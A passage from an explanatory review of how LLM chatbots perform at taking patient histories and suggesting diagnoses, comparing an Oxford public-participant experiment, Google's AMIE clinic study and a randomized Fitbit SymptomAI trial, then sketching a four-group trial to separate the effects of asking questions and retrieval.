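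In one of the better conversations, a participant reported "a pain in my tummy", and the model asked about food and stress. The participant replied that the pain was bad, lasted up to an hour and seemed to follow big meals. The model suggested overeating as the cause and recommended smaller portions, but didn't ask where the pain was or about fever or vomiting. It recommended seeing a doctor only when the participant raised the idea. Twelve conversations from two scenarios are too few to estimate a rate, but long conversations gave the models the most chances to ask questions.

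Asking more questions would not have prevented every error. In 14 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the first message already contained enough information. The models made other mistakes, such as focusing on one incidental term, like "Saudi Arabia". Twice they gave a correct answer first, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more details.

### Correct suggestions that participants did not use

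The larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were on the doctors' list. Participants then named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were on the list, little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

This weakens the case for giving patients a broader differential. A doctor can use a list of five diseases to choose the next test, but a person with no medical training may be unable to tell which of the five fits. The model in these conversations had the medical knowledge to rank them but often didn't, so participants had to. Some relied on other cues, including one who explained a choice by noting that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

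The setting may explain part of the drop. Participants received £2.25 and were not ill, so they had less reason to read carefully than someone in pain. But the written scenario gave them an organized list of symptoms to copy from, which real patients don't have. The models also dated from 2024. Newer ones might ask more and explain better, but higher scores on medical exams would not show that they do. For some scenarios, the models correctly answered more than 80 percent of exam questions on the same conditions, while fewer than 20 percent of the people using them succeeded.

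Simulated participants did not reproduce these results either. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants, it named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far above the human figure. It also did well on different scenarios than people did, though with only ten scenarios per model, the researchers could have missed a moderate relationship between simulated and human performance. The result is still a reason to doubt that the gains measured with simulated patients in MediQ or MedClarify would carry over unchanged to people.

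### Recruiting patients at a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a system that leads the conversation itself. AMIE interviewed patients by text up to five days before an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*).

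The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and 114 patients signed the consent form and started a chat. Of these, 100 finished it and 98 also attended the appointment. Most of the losses were due to technical problems, though two patients turned out to have concerns that the study excluded.

The entry rules removed many of the harder cases. Patients had to have a single main complaint, speak English as their primary language and use a laptop or desktop computer. Clinic staff had already decided that these patients did not need emergency care. The researchers excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients.

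### How AMIE conducts a history

AMIE runs on Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models, with no additional medical training. Throughout the chat, it keeps a summary of the patient, a working differential, a list of missing information and a draft plan. It takes the patient through five phases:

1. **Intake.** AMIE asks for basic details and the main complaint.
2. **History.** It chooses questions to fit its working differential and the gaps in its information.
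3. **Validation.** It asks questions to separate the remaining diagnoses, then summarizes what it has understood so the patient can correct it.
4. **Assessment.** It presents possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with a clinician.
5. **Wrap-up.** It answers the patient's questions and sometimes revises its assessment.

The summary in the third phase addresses one of the losses in the Oxford experiment, because a patient who notices an error or omission in it can point this out before AMIE gives a differential.

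Eight weeks after the appointment, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed each patient's chart to settle the final diagnosis. AMIE's differential had included that diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 of 98 cases (90 percent). It was among the first three in 73 cases and came first in 55.

These are good results for a system that could not examine patients or read their records, but the reference diagnoses were not fully independent of AMIE. In 52 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis, and the chart often contained only the clinician's judgment. The clinicians had received AMIE's list before the visit, so the list may have influenced some of the diagnoses used to grade AMIE. AMIE was somewhat less accurate in the 46 cases that a test confirmed, which is consistent with such influence, but those cases may instead have been harder.

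Physicians who did not know the source of each differential diagnosis rated AMIE's and the clinicians' about equally. The clinicians had the advantage of the patient's record, an examination and AMIE's transcript. The clinicians' management plans scored higher than AMIE's for practicality and cost-effectiveness.

Brodeur and colleagues also tracked AMIE's working differential from turn to turn. Its confidence rose during the chat by similar amounts whether the final differential was right or wrong. A rule that ended the questioning once AMIE's confidence was high enough would therefore have stopped many conversations with a wrong differential as readily as those with a right one. The differential also improved over the conversations that ended with the right diagnosis, but not over the others. This is weak evidence that the questions helped, because the researchers had sorted the conversations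 by how they ended.

### No safety stops, but several corrections

A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and had instructions to stop it for an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the chat, a potential for clinical harm, or a request from the patient. Nobody had to stop a chat, but with 100 conversations, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be about 3 in 100.

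Brodeur and colleagues describe three occasions when supervisors stepped in without stopping the chat. In one, the supervisor clarified a patient's symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. In another, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE after it placed a past operation in the future. According to a Live Well News report on the published study, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians made corrections or additions in up to six chats.

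The first of these matters most to the case for asking. A human checked for an emergency that AMIE had left unclear, and the count of safety stops doesn't include that check. Every patient also had a debriefing with the supervisor, who could correct errors before the patient acted on them. The study is evidence that AMIE can interview screened patients under close supervision. It had no comparison group of patients without AMIE, took place at one hospital and was funded by Google's parent company.

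### Two studies of different things

| | Oxford experiment | AMIE clinic study |
|---|---|---|
| People | Members of the public with written scenarios | Patients with their own symptoms |
| Who leads the conversation | The participant | AMIE |
| Who checks it | Nobody | A physician during the chat, then the patient's clinician |
| What the researchers measured | The conditions and level of care that participants chose | Safety stops, quality of the chat, patients' and clinicians' views, accuracy of AMIE's differential |
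| Comparison group | People using their usual sources | None |

The gap between AMIE's 90 percent and the 34.5 percent in Oxford does not show that an interview solves the problem, because AMIE's figure describes the system's list of up to seven diagnoses, while the Oxford figure describes what participants concluded. The closest Oxford equivalent is the 66 to 73 percent of conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition, usually with far fewer suggestions than AMIE gave. Brodeur and colleagues did not test whether patients could pick out the right diagnosis from AMIE's list. In Oxford, the largest drop in accuracy came when participants had to choose among the model's suggestions.

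Neither study isolates the effect of asking questions before answering, because the Oxford participants led all their conversations and AMIE interviewed all its patients. The studies also differed in their models, participants, cases and scoring.

The effect of retrieval is just as hard to isolate. Command R+ searched the web before answering, and it mentioned a relevant condition in conversation more often than the other two models, although it was the least accurate on the full scenarios. Search may have helped, but Command R+ is a different model from GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the study did not test it without search. Its users did not end up naming more relevant conditions. The control group did their own searches and had the best results on conditions, but they also read and judged the pages themselves. The AMIE study did not compare results with and without retrieval.

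### A randomized comparison of interviews

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. The baseline version used Gemini 2.0 Flash with an instruction to stay on health topics, so the user led the conversation. The second version asked a fixed set of standard history questions, and the third could skip irrelevant ones. The fourth and fifth chose their own questions, but the fourth gave a provisional differential diagnosis at every turn, while the fifth waited until the end.

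All four interviewing versions beat the baseline. The right diagnosis was among the first five in 77.5 percent of cases with the standard questions and 72.1 percent when the model chose its own, a difference that could be due to chance. Breda and colleagues report an average gain of 27.57 percent over the baseline. This gain seems to be relative, which would put the baseline at about 59 percent.

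The result is more direct evidence for asking questions than any finding from Oxford or Boston, because the study assigned interviews at random. It gives little support to the idea that the model needs to tailor its questions, since a standard set did at least as well, as did the fixed list of tests in DynamicDx. The version that showed its provisional differential at every turn still beat the baseline, so giving early answers did not cancel the benefit of further questions.

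The evidence on accuracy comes from a small part of the trial. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and clinicians reviewed 517 of their cases. Randomization makes the five full groups comparable, but the people in each who reported a diagnosis may differ. Some participants reported theirs at the start, so they may have known what they had and described their symptoms accordingly. The trial had no retrieval group, and its main accuracy score measures the chatbot's list, not what users understood or did next.

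### A trial with four groups

A trial could separate the effect of asking questions from the effect of retrieval by randomly assigning patients to four versions of one model. Suppose the 45-year-old woman has booked an appointment and writes that she is tired all the time and her joints hurt. She and every other patient would write their opening messages before being assigned, so that the groups start with the same kind of information.

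| Group | What the model does next |
|---|---|
| Answer | Gives its differential at once |
| Retrieve | Searches a fixed collection with her message, then gives its differential |
| Ask | Asks up to ten questions, then gives its differential |
| Ask and retrieve | Asks up to ten questions, searches with the whole conversation, then gives its differential |

The researchers would have to use the same model throughout. AMIE's team switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Flash version after 50 patients, which would distort a comparison if it affected the groups unequally. The answer format and maximum number of diagnoses should also be the same for every group. In the fourth group, the search should come after the questions. Using retrieved pages to suggest questions as well, as in InfoGatherer, would be a different treatment and would need a fifth group.

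Suppose the model's first diagnosis is right for 50 percent of patients in the first group, 54 percent in the second, 64 percent in the third and 65 percent in the fourth. Asking would then add 14 points without retrieval and 11 points with it. Retrieval would add 4 points without questions but only 1 point after them. The effect of the combination beyond the two separate effects is:

interaction = (ask and retrieve − ask) − (retrieve − answer) = 1 − 4 = −3 points

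A negative interaction would mean that retrieval helps less once the model has the patient's answers. Retrieval could also help more, because "an hour of morning stiffness" is a much better search query than "my joints hurt".

With accuracy near 50 percent, the trial would need about 770 patients for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point effect of asking, averaged over the groups with and without retrieval. It would need about 3,070 for the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference in the effect of asking between those groups. At the AMIE study's pace, one clinic would need four to five years to recruit 770 patients, so the trial would have to run at several clinics.

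Some of the comparison needs no extra patients. After the trial, the researchers could run the model on every opening message and every completed interview, with and without retrieval, so that each patient serves as their own control for the model's differential diagnosis. This would estimate the effect of retrieval on accuracy much more precisely than comparing different people, but it could not show how patients react to the questions or the answer.

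The trial should therefore score the patient's conclusions as well as the model's. After the chat, the patient would write down what she thinks she might have and where she plans to go for care, as the Oxford participants did. If the model listed rheumatoid arthritis first but she wrote "wear and tear", the interview would have worked but the explanation would have failed. The trial should count missed emergencies and needless urgent visits separately. It should also keep patients who give up halfway through the questions in their group's results, because accuracy among those who finish does not reflect how many people the questionnaire drives away.

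The patient's clinician should record a diagnosis before seeing the model's list, and reviewers who don't know which group the patient was in should decide the final diagnosis. A physician would still have to watch the chats and intervene if necessary. The researchers should save the model's advice as it stood before each intervention and count the interventions in each group, so that a physician's good question isn't credited to the model.
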